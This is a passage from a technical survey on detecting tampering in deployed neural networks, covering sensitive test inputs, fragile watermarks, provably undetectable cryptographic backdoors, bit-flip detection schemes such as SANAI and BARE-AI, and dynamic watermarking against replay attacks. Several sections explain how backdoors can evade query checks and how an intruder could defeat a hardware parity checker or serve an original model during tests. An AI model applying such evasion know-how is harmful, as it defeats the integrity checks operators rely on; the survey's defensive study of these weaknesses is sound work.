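If a model runs on a cloud host or is sealed inside a device, the operator can't hash its weights, and a dishonest host could report the hash of the original model while serving a different one. The operator can still record the approved model's answers to some chosen inputs, send the same inputs to the deployed model later and look for differences. Owners use trigger sets similarly to prove ownership, but they train the model so that its answers survive retraining, as Hoque and colleagues do with their key set. To detect tampering, the operator needs inputs whose answers change easily when the model is altered.

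### Inputs that react to changed weights

In *VerIDeep*, He, Zhang and Lee (2018) proposed a way to create "sensitive samples", which are inputs whose outputs depend as strongly as possible on a model's weights. Gao and colleagues credit them with starting the field. A customer who uploads a model to a cloud host keeps a copy and uses it to make these samples by slightly altering ordinary inputs. The method does not change the model.

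Write the model's *i*th output as *f*ᵢ(**W**, **x**), where **W** stands for the weights and **x** for the input. If someone changes the weights by a small amount **Δw**, the output changes by roughly

*f*ᵢ(**W** + **Δw**, **x**) − *f*ᵢ(**W**, **x**) ≈ (∂*f*ᵢ/∂**W**) · **Δw**.

The customer can't know **Δw** in advance, so the software looks for the input with the largest gradients:

**v** = argmaxₓ Σᵢ ‖∂*f*ᵢ(**W**, **x**)/∂**W**‖²

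The test input **v** must be within a small distance of a natural input, and its values must be in the valid range, such as 0 to 255 for pixels. Otherwise, the host could recognise the test and answer it from a saved copy of the original model.

For example, a single neuron might take two inputs between 0 and 1 and output max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂). When the output is positive, its gradient with respect to the two weights is (*x*₁, *x*₂), so the sensitivity is *x*₁² + *x*₂².

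| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Sensitivity | Original output | Output with weights 2.1 and −1 | Output with weights 2.1 and −1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.2) | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2.00 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only the first weight changes, the output for (1, 1), the most sensitive input, shifts twice as much as the output for (0.5, 0.2). When both weights change, the two effects cancel out for (1, 1), but (1, 0) reveals the change. The last input reveals neither change because it leaves the neuron inactive and the output at zero.

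To deal with inactive neurons, He and colleagues generate 100 candidate samples and repeatedly choose the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered. In a face recogniser, ten samples activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons. Their method does not deal with changes that cancel out. In the approximation above, *n* samples with *r* outputs each can rule out at most *n* × *r* independent directions of change, while a large network has millions of weights. Ordinary tampering is unlikely to follow one of the remaining directions exactly, but an attacker who knew the samples could aim for one.

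He et al. tested the samples on altered image classifiers. For a customer who sees only the model's top label, the table gives the percentage of trials in which that label changed for at least one sample.

| Change to the model | 1 sample | 2 samples | 3 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face recogniser | 94.1 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 87.68 | 99.97 | 99.99 | 100 |
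| Stop signs misread as "100 km/h" | 97.90 | 99.97 | 100 | 100 |
| Weights stored in 8 bits instead of 32 | 50.29 | 84.68 | 95.23 | 99.14 |

Compression was the hardest change to detect, requiring ten samples to reach a detection rate of 99.96 per cent. If the model returned its top three labels, one sample was enough to detect any of the four changes. Ordinary images were far less effective, and testing with two of them detected the first stop-sign attack in only 10.6 per cent of trials.

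He and colleagues seem to have made one altered model for each attack and repeated the trials with different samples. The 99.97 per cent is therefore the share of sample pairs that exposed that particular model, and the method's detection rate across all altered models could be different. They also tested smaller changes by adding random noise to some of the weights in a single-layer face classifier, and detected over 95 per cent of cases where 1 per cent of the weights had changed.

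More detailed output didn't always make compression easier to detect. With two samples, comparing the top score rounded to two decimals detected compression in only 69.92 per cent of trials, less often than comparing the label did, because many scores rounded to 100 per cent. A customer who receives both the label and the score should compare both.

### Inputs on either side of a boundary

Gao and colleagues classify fragile watermarks by whether creating the mark requires the model's weights and whether checking it does. DeepiSign requires the weights for both steps, while VerIDeep requires them only to create the samples. A 2022 scheme by Yin and others requires them for neither. It uses only the protected model's answers to train a generative network, which produces inputs for which the model assigns almost equal probability to every class. This would suit an operator who has never had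 a copy of the weights, although Gao and colleagues warn that such networks are difficult to train reliably.

Yin's inputs lie close to a decision boundary, where the model switches from one answer to another, so a small change to the model can change the label. But a single input near the boundary can reveal movement in only one direction. In another scheme from 2024, the developer changes an input in tiny steps until its label changes, then keeps the last input before the switch and the first one after it, so that the boundary lies between them.

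Suppose the neuron above raises an alarm whenever 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ is greater than 1. With *x*₁ fixed at 0.6, the boundary is at *x*₂ = 0.2. The developer could keep the inputs with *x*₂ = 0.19 and 0.21, which give scores of 1.01 and 0.99. If someone raises the first weight from 2 to 2.02, both scores exceed 1 and the second label changes. If someone lowers it to 1.98, both scores fall below 1 and the first label changes. Raising it from 2 to 2.005 changes neither label, so the check misses it. Moving the two inputs closer together would allow the check to detect smaller changes.

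Each pair takes two queries and needs only the top label. Researchers measure sensitivity differently, so it is hard to say whether pairs detect more than sensitive samples do. Some report how often at least one label in a set changes, and others report the share of samples whose labels change. Gao and colleagues call for a common benchmark.

Yuan and others designed a "semi-fragile" scheme to tolerate light pruning and compression but still detect backdoors. It moves samples towards the decision boundary while keeping their scores similar to those of natural images. Gao and colleagues think the right balance is hard to find. An intruder's change would also go undetected if it affected the samples as mildly as light pruning or compression does.

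### A picture as the answer

*Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks* applies the idea to models that output a whole picture. In the main experiments, the networks learned to reproduce their input, unless it had a small purple patch in the top left corner. In that case, they had to output a plain green picture. The developer trains for both at once:

*L* = MSE(input, output) + α × MSE(green picture, output for the trigger)

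MSE is the mean squared error between two pictures, and α sets the weight of the mark. To check the mark, the operator needs the full output picture and calculates its correlation with the expected one. A correlation of 1 means the pictures match, and 0 means they are unrelated. The mark counts as intact if the correlation is above 0.95.

The experimenters watermarked seven network designs on each of three image datasets. All 21 intact networks scored at least 0.998. No network scored above 0.55 after one or five passes of fine-tuning, or after retraining with a different trigger and response, so the check detected all 63 changes. All of these changes involved retraining, and the experimenters didn't test small changes to a few weights.

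False alarms depended on which picture the network was expected to output. When it was a photograph of a flower instead of a plain colour, four of the seven intact networks scored between 0.90 and 0.94 and failed the check because their designs lose fine detail. A supplier would probably notice this before delivery and choose a simpler picture. One trigger image could be enough for a check, although the paper's rule requires every image in the trigger set to pass.

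Nine patches of the wrong colour or in the wrong place scored at most 0.06, so an intruder is unlikely to find the trigger with a few guesses. According to the paper, however, an intruder who knows the trigger and the expected picture could alter the model and still pass the check.

### When two devices disagree

He et al. claim that their method raises no false alarms because a network always gives the same output for the same input. That is true as long as the software and the processor stay the same. They report no tests across different devices, where rounding can change the output.

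A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In the usual 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't hold 100,000,001. Reordering the sum as (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Processors divide long sums among their parallel units in different ways, so two intact copies of a network can produce slightly different scores. Most inputs still get the same label, but a sample close to the boundary between two labels may get a different one.

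Suppose a host spreads its work over several types of processor, and each of ten samples has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting a different label because the processors round differently. About 1 per cent of checks would then raise a false alarm. An operator who checked every hour would see one about every four days.

The customer can reduce this risk by running the approved model on every type of processor the host may use and discarding samples whose labels differ. The customer can also choose samples whose scores are too far from the boundary for rounding to change their labels, although the check will then miss some small changes to the weights. If the model returns scores, the customer should allow a small difference between them instead of comparing rounded values. Scores of 0.12499 and 0.12501 are almost identical, but they round to 0.12 and 0.13.

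Storing the weights in 8 bits also changes the scores, and He and colleagues treat this as a breach because the customer has paid for the full model. A host might regard it as routine optimisation. The contract should specify whether it is allowed, since a query check can't determine that.

### A backdoor that no query will find

So far, the operator's chance of detecting a change has depended on choosing good inputs. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that for some backdoors, no practical choice of inputs will reveal the change. Informally, their theorem is that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable.

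A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but digital signatures depend on them, so an operator who trusts signatures already assumes they exist. "Black-box undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one by querying it with more than a negligible advantage. "Non-replicable" means that seeing inputs that activate the backdoor doesn't help someone who lacks the secret key make new ones.

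The construction adds a hidden signature check to the original classifier. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the modified model outputs an answer chosen by the attacker. Otherwise, it outputs the original classifier's answer, so anyone without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ.

This also covers any fixed set of queries that the operator can prepare efficiently without the key. Suppose a set of *n* queries has probability *p* of containing at least one input on which the models differ. Someone who picked a query from the set at random would then find such an input with probability at least *p*/*n*. If no efficient method can succeed with probability greater than δ, then

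*p* ≤ *n*δ.

If δ were 2⁻¹²⁸, an operator who sent a billion queries a second for a century would have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of finding the backdoor. Sensitive samples would not improve those odds, because the model keeps its original weights, which still produce the same scores. The backdoors that He and colleagues detected had changed weights that the samples depended on.

The theorem covers only what an operator can learn from the model's answers. An operator who could compute a hash of the whole model would detect the added check. The construction also needs room in the input for a signature, and a 512-bit signature would not fit in a water classifier's input of nine 32-bit values, which total 288 bits. This size limit offers little protection, because a shorter secret code would fit and a fixed set of queries would be very unlikely to include it.

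Fine-tuning the model may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change under ordinary gradient training. In such a network, the gradients that He and colleagues maximise would be zero for every input, so their method could not find any sensitive samples.

An attacker needs more than poisoned training data to plant a backdoor with this kind of cryptographic protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through its training labels. If training can teach the model to recognise the secret trigger rule, a defender can learn the rule by running the same training. The defender needs access to the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including inputs that activate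 the backdoor. An operator who can only send queries has neither, though an investigation after an incident might recover some of those inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest a defence that doesn't require finding the backdoor. The operator adds random noise to each input several times and averages the answers, which requires only query access. Their proof covers models with a bounded numerical output, as many controllers have, and assumes that the correct output changes smoothly with the input. The noise has to be larger than the attacker's change to the input, but too much noise makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that still works despite it.

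### Signed triggers as watermarks

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built and tested the signature construction on image classifiers. Without a valid signature, their backdoored CIFAR-10 model classified 92.29 per cent of test images correctly, the same share as the clean model. Valid signatures reduced its accuracy to 0.80 per cent.

However, the hidden check was slow. With one type of signature, extracting the message and signature from an image took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying it. The theorem does not cover this delay, and an operator who timed the answers might notice it, but an attacker could probably shorten it with faster code.

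Ngo and colleagues also use the construction as an ownership mark. The owner signs 100 trigger images and assigns each a label calculated from the image and a secret key. An auditor who submits the images with their signatures gets the assigned labels every time. Without valid signatures, the CIFAR-10 model gave 14 per cent of the assigned labels and the ImageNet model gave none. In a related test with 100 simulated users, each user's copy had its own set of labels so the owner could trace a leaked copy. No CIFAR-10 copy matched more than 23 per cent of another user's labels.

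Ngo and colleagues prove that the mark survives any change to the classifier, because the signature check doesn't use the classifier's weights. An intruder could therefore replace the entire classifier and leave the signature check in place, and the model would still pass with a perfect score. The proof assumes that nobody removes the signature check, but a thief who has the model file could delete it. The mark is therefore better suited to proving ownership of sealed or hosted models than of stolen files.

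### Test queries to a live controller

Even a sensitive sample that looks like an ordinary input can be dangerous to send to a live controller, because the controller may respond with the wrong command for that moment. If a vehicle's controller received a test picture of an empty road while a pedestrian was crossing, it might accelerate.

An engineer could run test queries between control steps. A controller that issues a command every 100 milliseconds and takes 20 milliseconds to calculate it has time for a test query in between. A separate device would have to discard the test answer before it reached the motors. That device should not signal to the controller that a test is under way, since a tampered controller could switch to the original model for the test. Some controllers also store information from earlier inputs, so the engineer would have to restore their memory to its earlier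 state after the test, or the test could affect later commands.

An operator who has a trusted copy of the model can avoid test queries by running the copy on the same live inputs and comparing the answers. An ordinary input is less likely than a test query to reveal tampering, but there are many more ordinary inputs. In He and colleagues' first stop-sign attack, two ordinary images revealed the change 10.6 per cent of the time, or about 5.5 per cent per image. At that rate, 100 independent images would reveal it 99.6 per cent of the time. Successive camera frames are similar, so in practice more images would be needed.

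The comparison would also expose a cryptographic backdoor added after approval, but only once the attacker used it.

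## Detecting changed bits in memory while the model runs

A signature check at start-up can't reveal bits that flip later in the device's working copy of the weights. Low supply voltage, ageing chips and radiation can cause such flips, and an attacker can cause them deliberately. The best-known method of attack is RowHammer, in which a program accesses the same rows of a memory chip so often that charge leaks from the rows beside them. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) assumes an attacker with an ordinary user account on the machine that runs the network. On a controller that runs only the plant's own software, an intruder would first have to get a program onto the device, so accidental errors may be the more common problem.

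Some memory chips store extra bits and use them to repair a single wrong bit in each word. This corrects most accidental errors, but Yan and colleagues report that advanced RowHammer attacks can get past it.

### Why the sign bit matters

Suppose the device stores each weight as an 8-bit whole number, in steps of 0.01. It stores a weight of 0.50 as 50, which is 00110010 in binary. The leftmost bit counts as −128 and determines the sign.

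| Flipped bit | Bits in memory | Stored number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 00110010 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Lowest | 00110011 | 51 | 0.51 |
| Sign | 10110010 | −78 | −0.78 |

Flipping the lowest bit moves the weight by one step, which will hardly affect the network's output, while flipping the sign bit moves it by 128 steps, half of the whole range.

A few random bit flips rarely do much harm in a large network, so attackers search for the bits that matter most. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that cut an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent by flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million.

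### Parity hidden in the weights

Error-correcting codes add parity bits, which a device computes from the data and later uses to check it. The simplest code uses a single bit that records whether the number of ones is odd. With several parity bits that cover overlapping parts of the data, the device can also work out which bit is wrong and flip it back. Parity bits normally take up extra memory, but *SANAI* hides them in the weights using a method from watermarking.

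To decide which layers to protect, the developer first flips 2 per cent of the bits in one layer at a time and measures how much accuracy the network loses. In the networks tested, the most fragile layers were often small ones near the input. For language models, the developer has to use gradients to find the fragile layers. When the experimenters instead ranked layers by the size of their weights, they protected none of the ten weights that one attack changed.

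The developer then computes parity bits for the top three or four bits of each weight in those layers. The stronger of two codes adds 88 parity bits to each group of 48 such bits, for example four bits from each of 12 weights, and can repair up to 12 wrong bits in the group. A secret key assigns weights to groups, so an attacker who alters neighbouring weights will usually damage many groups slightly instead of damaging one beyond repair.

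Finally, the developer scrambles each parity bit with the key and writes the result into the lowest bits of the more robust layers, called carriers. In the simplest version, a key bit of 1 reverses the parity bit and a key bit of 0 leaves it unchanged. Someone with the wrong key reads each parity bit correctly only half the time. When the device reads the weights, it regenerates the key bits, recovers the parity, and repairs every group that has no more errors than the code can correct.

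The carriers have limited room. If the developer protects three bits per weight, each protected weight needs 3 × 88/48 = 5.5 parity bits, and a carrier weight holds at most five. The developer can therefore protect a share ρ of the model only if

5.5ρ ≤ 5(1 − ρ),

which gives the limit of about 48 per cent that *SANAI* reports. With four protected bits per weight, the limit falls to about 41 per cent.

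If each bit is wrong with probability *p* and the parity itself is intact, the chance that a group has too many errors to repair is

P(more than 12 errors) = Σₖ₌₁₃⁴⁸ (48 choose *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ.

The chance of failure is 3.4 in a million when 6 per cent of bits are wrong, and rises to 15 per cent when 20 per cent are wrong. *SANAI* gives 1.3 in 10,000 for an error rate of 3 per cent, which must be a mistake, since fewer errors can't make failure more likely. The formula gives about one in a billion.

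### Random errors, chosen flips and retraining

The researchers tested the software version on graphics processors by altering stored weights and measuring accuracy. With 12 per cent of the bits in its protected layers flipped, a ResNet-18 classified 93.06 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.09 per cent when intact. At that error rate, nearly two thirds of 8-bit weights contain at least one wrong bit, and an unprotected copy is no more accurate than chance.

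According to the abstract, accuracy stays within about one percentage point up to this error rate, but ViT-B/16 lost 7.7 points on ImageNet and EfficientNet-B0 lost 9.6 on CIFAR-100. In most of these tests, the experimenters assumed that errors never reach the carriers. When they damaged the carriers too, ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 89.34 per cent, compared with 10.78 per cent for the unprotected network.

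Scattering the weights across groups allowed the code to repair 500 chosen bit flips. The experimenters used the weaker code, which repairs up to four errors per group. With neighbouring weights grouped together, 22 groups had too many errors to repair, and ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10.1 per cent. After the key scattered the weights, the same flips caused no more than three errors in any group, and accuracy returned to 94.9 per cent.

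Bit flips outside the protected layers remain a problem. After 500 flips, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet scored only 1.5 per cent. The software had repaired every protected group, but 90 per cent of the weights had no protection. Ten flips cut the exam score of the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 27 per cent. Protecting 20 per cent of its weights didn't help, because they did not include the attacked layer. Protecting 30 per cent restored the score to its original 71 per cent.

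*SANAI* also describes an "adaptive" attacker who takes the repair into account, but this attacker flips only sign bits in protected layers, where the code can always repair them. A real attacker who knew the scheme would look for damaging bits to flip in the unprotected layers.

The experimenters fine-tuned two protected networks for ten passes through the data. Every parity bit stayed the same at the two lower learning rates, and at most 0.004 per cent changed at the highest rate. So the hidden parity survives gentle retraining, but the test doesn't show that the check would detect retraining. The parity still describes the top bits as they were before the update, so if fine-tuning changes one of them, the decoder may treat the change as damage and undo it. Recomputing the parity after every update would therefore be safer, although *SANAI* states that engineers can adapt a protected model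 without embedding new parity.

### The hardware checker

The low hardware overhead reported in the abstract is for a separate, simpler design that detects errors but does not repair them. It checks the weights in blocks of 16 as they move from memory to the arithmetic units. Each block has 14 parity bits, which are stored in the lowest bits of 14 of the weights and cover the top seven bits of all 16. The design always detects one to four wrong bits among the 126 parity and covered bits.

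The designers tested the checker in simulation and used chip-design software to estimate its size and power. They did not build a physical chip. The full paper supports the four main figures, with some qualifications:

- The extra area of 0.41 per cent is a share of the chip's logic and leaves out its memories.
- The extra dynamic power of 0.63 per cent comes from simulated activity (113.81 milliwatts instead of 113.11). The designers call it "directional", because they couldn't simulate the finished circuit with exact timing.
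- The checker does need no added memory, since the parity replaces existing bits. Storing the same parity separately would add 10.94 per cent.
- The checker caught all 70,192 flips that the designers injected, one at a time. However, the lowest bits of the other two weights in each block lie outside the code, so it can't detect every single-bit flip. A flip there moves a weight by only one step.

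Another checker was closer to the original watermarking method, which hides one bit in a weighted sum of the block. It missed every flipped sign bit because the sum's pattern repeats every 128 steps, and a sign flip moves the sum by exactly that much.

The checker raises a flag and leaves the repair to software. Repairing weights in hardware was rejected because it would have required a buffer as large as the whole weight file, and because the circuit silently wrote wrong weights 47 per cent of the time when a block had three wrong bits.

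The secret key protects the hardware checker less than its designers claim, because an attacker without the key can avoid detection by flipping a data bit and its stored parity bit together. For example, a block with data bits 1 and 0 has a parity of 1, and if the key bit is 1, memory holds the inverted parity, 0. Flipping the first data bit and the stored parity bit leaves data bits of 0 and 0 and a stored 1. The checker uses the key to invert that 1 and gets 0, which is the correct parity for the changed data.

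The real code works the same way, except that the attacker has to change at least five bits in the same block. Accidents and crude attacks are unlikely to produce such a combination, but an intruder who can read and rewrite the stored weights could install a different model and adjust the parity to match. This weakness follows from the published design, although nobody seems to have tested it. *SANAI* includes compromised software in its threat model and states that nobody can forge the parity without the key. A cryptographic authentication code would fix this weakness but need a larger circuit. Without that code, the device still depends on its start-up signature check to detect a replaced model.

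### Checksums, hashes and activation statistics

Two earlier schemes store reference values outside the weights. *RADAR* (2021) adds up groups of weights taken from different places in a layer and reduces each sum to a two-bit signature, which the device compares with a secure copy during inference (when the model calculates an answer). With groups of 512 eight-bit weights, the signatures would add about 0.05 per cent to the model's size. *RADAR* tailors the checksum to attacks that search for the most damaging bits. Because each signature has only four possible values, an arbitrary change to many weights might go unnoticed about one time in four.

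In *HASHTAG*, Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021) use longer hashes but compute them only for the layers most vulnerable to bit flips, so a flip in any other layer doesn't affect the hashes. They claim provable bounds on detection and low overhead on embedded devices.

Rahaman and colleagues, two of whom also worked on SANAI, monitor the effects of the weights instead. Their BARE-AI monitor adds counters to the chip that collect statistics on each layer's activations, such as the share close to zero. A small classifier compares these with statistics from the intact network to detect whether something is wrong.

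| | *RADAR* | *HASHTAG* | *SANAI*, hardware checker | *BARE-AI* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects | Changed sums of weights | Changes in the most vulnerable layers | One to four wrong bits among the 126 covered in a block | Unusual activations |
| Delay | Checks during inference | Checks during inference | Checks each block as it arrives | About 6 clock cycles to decide, once it has the statistics |
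| Extra memory | Two bits per group | Hashes of the chosen layers | None | A few kilobytes on the chip |
| Extra computation | Under 1% more time, in simulation | Low, according to its designers | No added clock cycles | About 10% more time, under 3% more energy |
| False alarms | None expected | None expected | None on 100 simulated images | 2.9 to 4.2% in tests with one to eight flips |
| Repair | Restores some accuracy | None | Leaves it to software | Resets outlying weights to the layer's average |

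Checksums and hashes should raise no false alarms as long as the stored references are intact, because unchanged weights always give the same result. BARE-AI checks activations, which also depend on the input, so it has to estimate what is normal. It detected a single random bit flip with 91.3 per cent accuracy and eight flips with 97.4 per cent. In 32-bit weights, it did best on flips in the exponent, which change a weight greatly, and worst on flips in the fine digits, where accuracy was 70 to 75 per cent and the false positive rate was 10 to 15 per cent.

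These rates come from a combination of three classifiers running on a graphics processor. The hardware overhead was measured on a design with a much smaller classifier, for which Rahaman and colleagues report no separate detection rates. They also leave the effect of harmless input changes to future work. Images from a vehicle's camera produce different activations at dusk than at noon, so a monitor trained only on daylight images might raise a false alarm.

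The BARE-AI paper argues that its method has the same overhead however many bits an attacker flips, while an error-correcting code needs more parity bits to repair more errors. This is a fair objection to relying on error correction, but not to hashing, because a hash also stays the same length however many bits change.

BARE-AI's repair is much less exact than SANAI's. It can return a weight that has become implausibly large to a harmless value, but it may not detect a weight that has changed from 0.50 to −0.78. After 100 sign flips, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 29.3 to only 46.9 per cent, compared with 93.1 per cent before the attack. Another table in the paper gives 94.1 per cent for what appears to be the same test, but 46.9 per cent is more believable because 94.1 would exceed the undamaged network's accuracy.

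### A hundred commands a second

A controller that issues 100 commands a second has 10 milliseconds for each. Both recent test systems are slower than that, even without a check. SANAI's simulated chip takes 4,444,928 clock cycles to classify one small image, which is 0.14 seconds, or 14 control steps, at its maximum clock speed of about 32 MHz. Rahaman and colleagues report 0.62 to 1.27 seconds per image for their four networks without the monitor.

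On a faster chip, the percentage slowdown would matter more. BARE-AI's 10 per cent would add only half a millisecond to a network that took 5 milliseconds, but it would push one that took 9.5 milliseconds past the deadline. With RADAR's 1 per cent, the slower network would still meet the deadline. SANAI's checker adds no clock cycles but lengthens each cycle by an estimated 2.5 per cent, which would bring the slower network's total to about 9.7 milliseconds. The designers expect to remove this slowdown in the final chip layout.

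The alarm also has to arrive before the command takes effect. SANAI's checker checks every weight during each inference, so it can flag a flipped bit in the same control step. But the flag doesn't stop the calculation, so an engineer would have to add a circuit that holds back the command until the last block has passed.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle for BARE-AI. At a rate of 4.2 per cent, a controller that checked every step would raise about four false alarms a second. Requiring five alarms in a row would reduce this to about one a day if the errors were independent, but detecting a change would then take at least 50 milliseconds. Successive camera images are similar, though, so the errors would probably come in runs and make false alarms more frequent than that.

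A small controller may not need any of these schemes. We estimated earlier that a 1 GHz processor can hash 20 MB a second. If it spent 1 millisecond of every 10-millisecond step on hashing, it would hash a 1 MB model in 50 steps, or half a second. That is fast enough for most water treatment, but a vehicle travelling at 20 metres a second would cover 10 metres in that time. *RADAR* also points out that attackers can time their bit flips to avoid periodic checks.

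The device could then repair the damage by reloading the signed file from storage. At 100 MB a second, reloading 1 MB takes one control step. SANAI's correction is more useful where errors are too frequent for reloading to be practical, for example on a chip that runs its memory at very low voltage to save power. During either kind of repair, the controller needs the same fallback as after a failed signature check.

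Flipped bits can also affect the program that runs the network. Yan and colleagues reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in a widely used mathematics library, one at a time. In 85 cases an image classifier became less accurate, and in another 148 the program crashed or ran out of time. RADAR, HASHTAG and SANAI would miss these changes because they check only the weights. BARE-AI might detect abnormal activations, but its designers tested it only on flipped weights. The second computer described earlier, which compares commands, would be a better safeguard because the same bit is unlikely to flip in both machines.

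## Watermarked control signals for neural network controllers

A second computer that checks a controller's commands uses the same sensor readings as the controller, so false readings mislead both. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) describes how the Stuxnet worm recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and played them back in a loop to hide that it was destroying Iranian uranium centrifuges. Engineers call this a replay attack. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) says one reason these attacks have received so much attention from researchers is that the attacker needs no model of the plant.

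Dynamic watermarking makes replayed sensor recordings detectable, because they lack the physical effect of the secret signal in the current commands. Satchidanandan and Kumar credit Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli with first using this idea, in 2009, against replays. Their own work extends it to sensors that may report any values the attacker chooses.

### Two tests on the readings

Consider a plant with one reading *y* and one command *u*:

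*y*[t+1] = *a*·*y*[t] + *b*·*u*[t] + *w*[t+1]

Here *a* is the share of the current value that carries over to the next step, *b* is the effect of the command, and *w* is a random disturbance with standard deviation σ. The actuator adds a secret value *φ*[t] with standard deviation *s*, so the equipment receives *u*[t] + *φ*[t]. The sensor reports *z*[t], which may differ from the true *y*[t]. The checker subtracts everything it could have predicted without the secret value:

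*r*[t+1] = *z*[t+1] − *a*·*z*[t] − *b*·*u*[t]

If the sensor is honest, what remains is *r*[t+1] = *b*·*φ*[t] + *w*[t+1]. The secret value and the disturbance are independent, so their product averages to zero. Over a long run, the checker should therefore find that

- the average of *φ*[t]·*r*[t+1] is *b*·*s*² (the correlation test)
- the average of *r*[t+1]² is *b*²·*s*² + σ² (the variance test).

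For a plant with a single reading, Satchidanandan and Kumar replace the correlation test with a second variance test, in which the checker also subtracts *b*·*φ*[t] and expects a variance of σ². The two versions are equivalent. If *C* is the average in the correlation test, expanding the square gives (*b*²*s*² + σ²) − 2*bC* + *b*²*s*² = σ², so *C* = *b*·*s*².

The checker needs both tests. An attacker who knows the control rule could simulate the plant with invented disturbances and report the simulated readings. With the right amount of disturbance, these would pass the variance test, but they would fail the correlation test because the simulation lacks the secret values. An attacker could also add independent noise to honest readings, which would pass the correlation test but fail the variance test because the noise raises the variance. An attacker who controls the sensor can measure the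 true *y* and work out the sum *b*·*φ* + *w*, but can't tell how much of the sum comes from the secret value.

Suppose *b* is 1, *s* is 0.1 and σ is 0.2. For honest readings, the correlation should be 1 × 0.1² = 0.01. If an attacker plays back a recording, and the controller responds to it as it did originally, *r* contains the old secret values instead of the current ones. Old and new values are independent, so the expected correlation is zero. The variance is 0.05 in both cases, so the plain variance test would miss the replay. If the checker subtracts the current secret values first, the variance is 0.04 for honest readings and 0.06 for the recording, because the old values remain and subtracting the new ones adds their variance.

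### What the theorem covers

Let *v* be the distortion that a dishonest sensor adds to *r*. The theorem states that if the readings pass both tests over unlimited time, the average of *v*² is zero. This holds for every attack strategy, not just replays.

A short attack can still leave the average at zero, because ten seconds of false readings have no effect on an average over infinite time. Satchidanandan and Kumar therefore suggest applying the tests to a moving window of recent readings, with a threshold set by the acceptable false positive rate. *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests* (2019) cautions that finite windows are harder to analyse, because successive readings depend on one another.

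A small distortion can also have a large effect. The gap between the reported and the true value, *d* = *z* − *y*, follows

*d*[t+1] = *a*·*d*[t] + *v*[t+1].

If *a* is between −1 and 1, old errors shrink toward zero, and Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that the gap also has zero average power. If *a* is 1.1, a false offset of 0.01 grows to about 138 in 100 steps, while the reported values still look normal. If *a* is 1, as it roughly is for the position of a motor, the offset never goes away.

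The theorem assumes that the plant is linear, that the checker knows *a*, *b* and σ, and that the actuator adds the secret values as specified. These values must stay secret, because an attacker who can read the command after the actuator has added *φ* can put it into a simulation of the plant and pass both tests. The main results also assume that the disturbance is normally distributed. For other distributions, Satchidanandan and Kumar require a secret signal whose effect is as large as the disturbance, which raises the standard deviation of the plant's random input by 41 per cent.

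Later work relaxed some of these conditions, but all of the methods still start from linear equations. *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues, 2017) covers plants with several inputs and incomplete measurements, although its proof applies to a specified class of attacks. In its simulations of autonomous vehicles, only a well-designed test could distinguish a sensor attack from wind. *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2019) covers plants whose dynamics change over time, and *Covariance-Robust Dynamic Watermarking* (2020) allows for sensor noise whose size is unknown or slowly varying.

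### Signal strength and control quality

A stronger signal is easier to detect but disturbs the plant more. The table extends the example above to three signal strengths. It gives the number of readings the correlation test needs to limit both false positives and missed replays to about 0.1 per cent or less, with a threshold halfway between the two expected values. The last column follows from Satchidanandan and Kumar's formula for a controller that responds in proportion to the reading.

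| Standard deviation of the signal | Readings needed | Increase in the variance of the plant's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 690 | 6% |
| 0.1 | about 230 | 25% |
| 0.2 | about 115 | 100% |

At 100 readings a second, the setting in the middle row gives a decision every 2.3 seconds. Even at that pace, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about 38 false alarms a day.

*Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Goyal, Somarakis and colleagues, 2022) proposes designing the controller and the watermark signal together instead of adding a signal to a finished controller. The method alternates between adjusting the two until it finds a combination that small changes can't improve, though a better one may exist. The watermark's strength then stays fixed.

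Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2026), in *DynaMark*, vary the strength while the machine runs. (They reserve the term "dynamic watermarking" for this and call a signal of fixed strength "static".) Their detector keeps a running belief *d*, the probability that a replay is under way. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, reads the latest measurement and this belief and chooses the variance of the next secret value. Its reward is

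−ω₁·|*φ*| − ω₂·(deviation from the path without a signal) + ω₃·|0.5 − *d*|.

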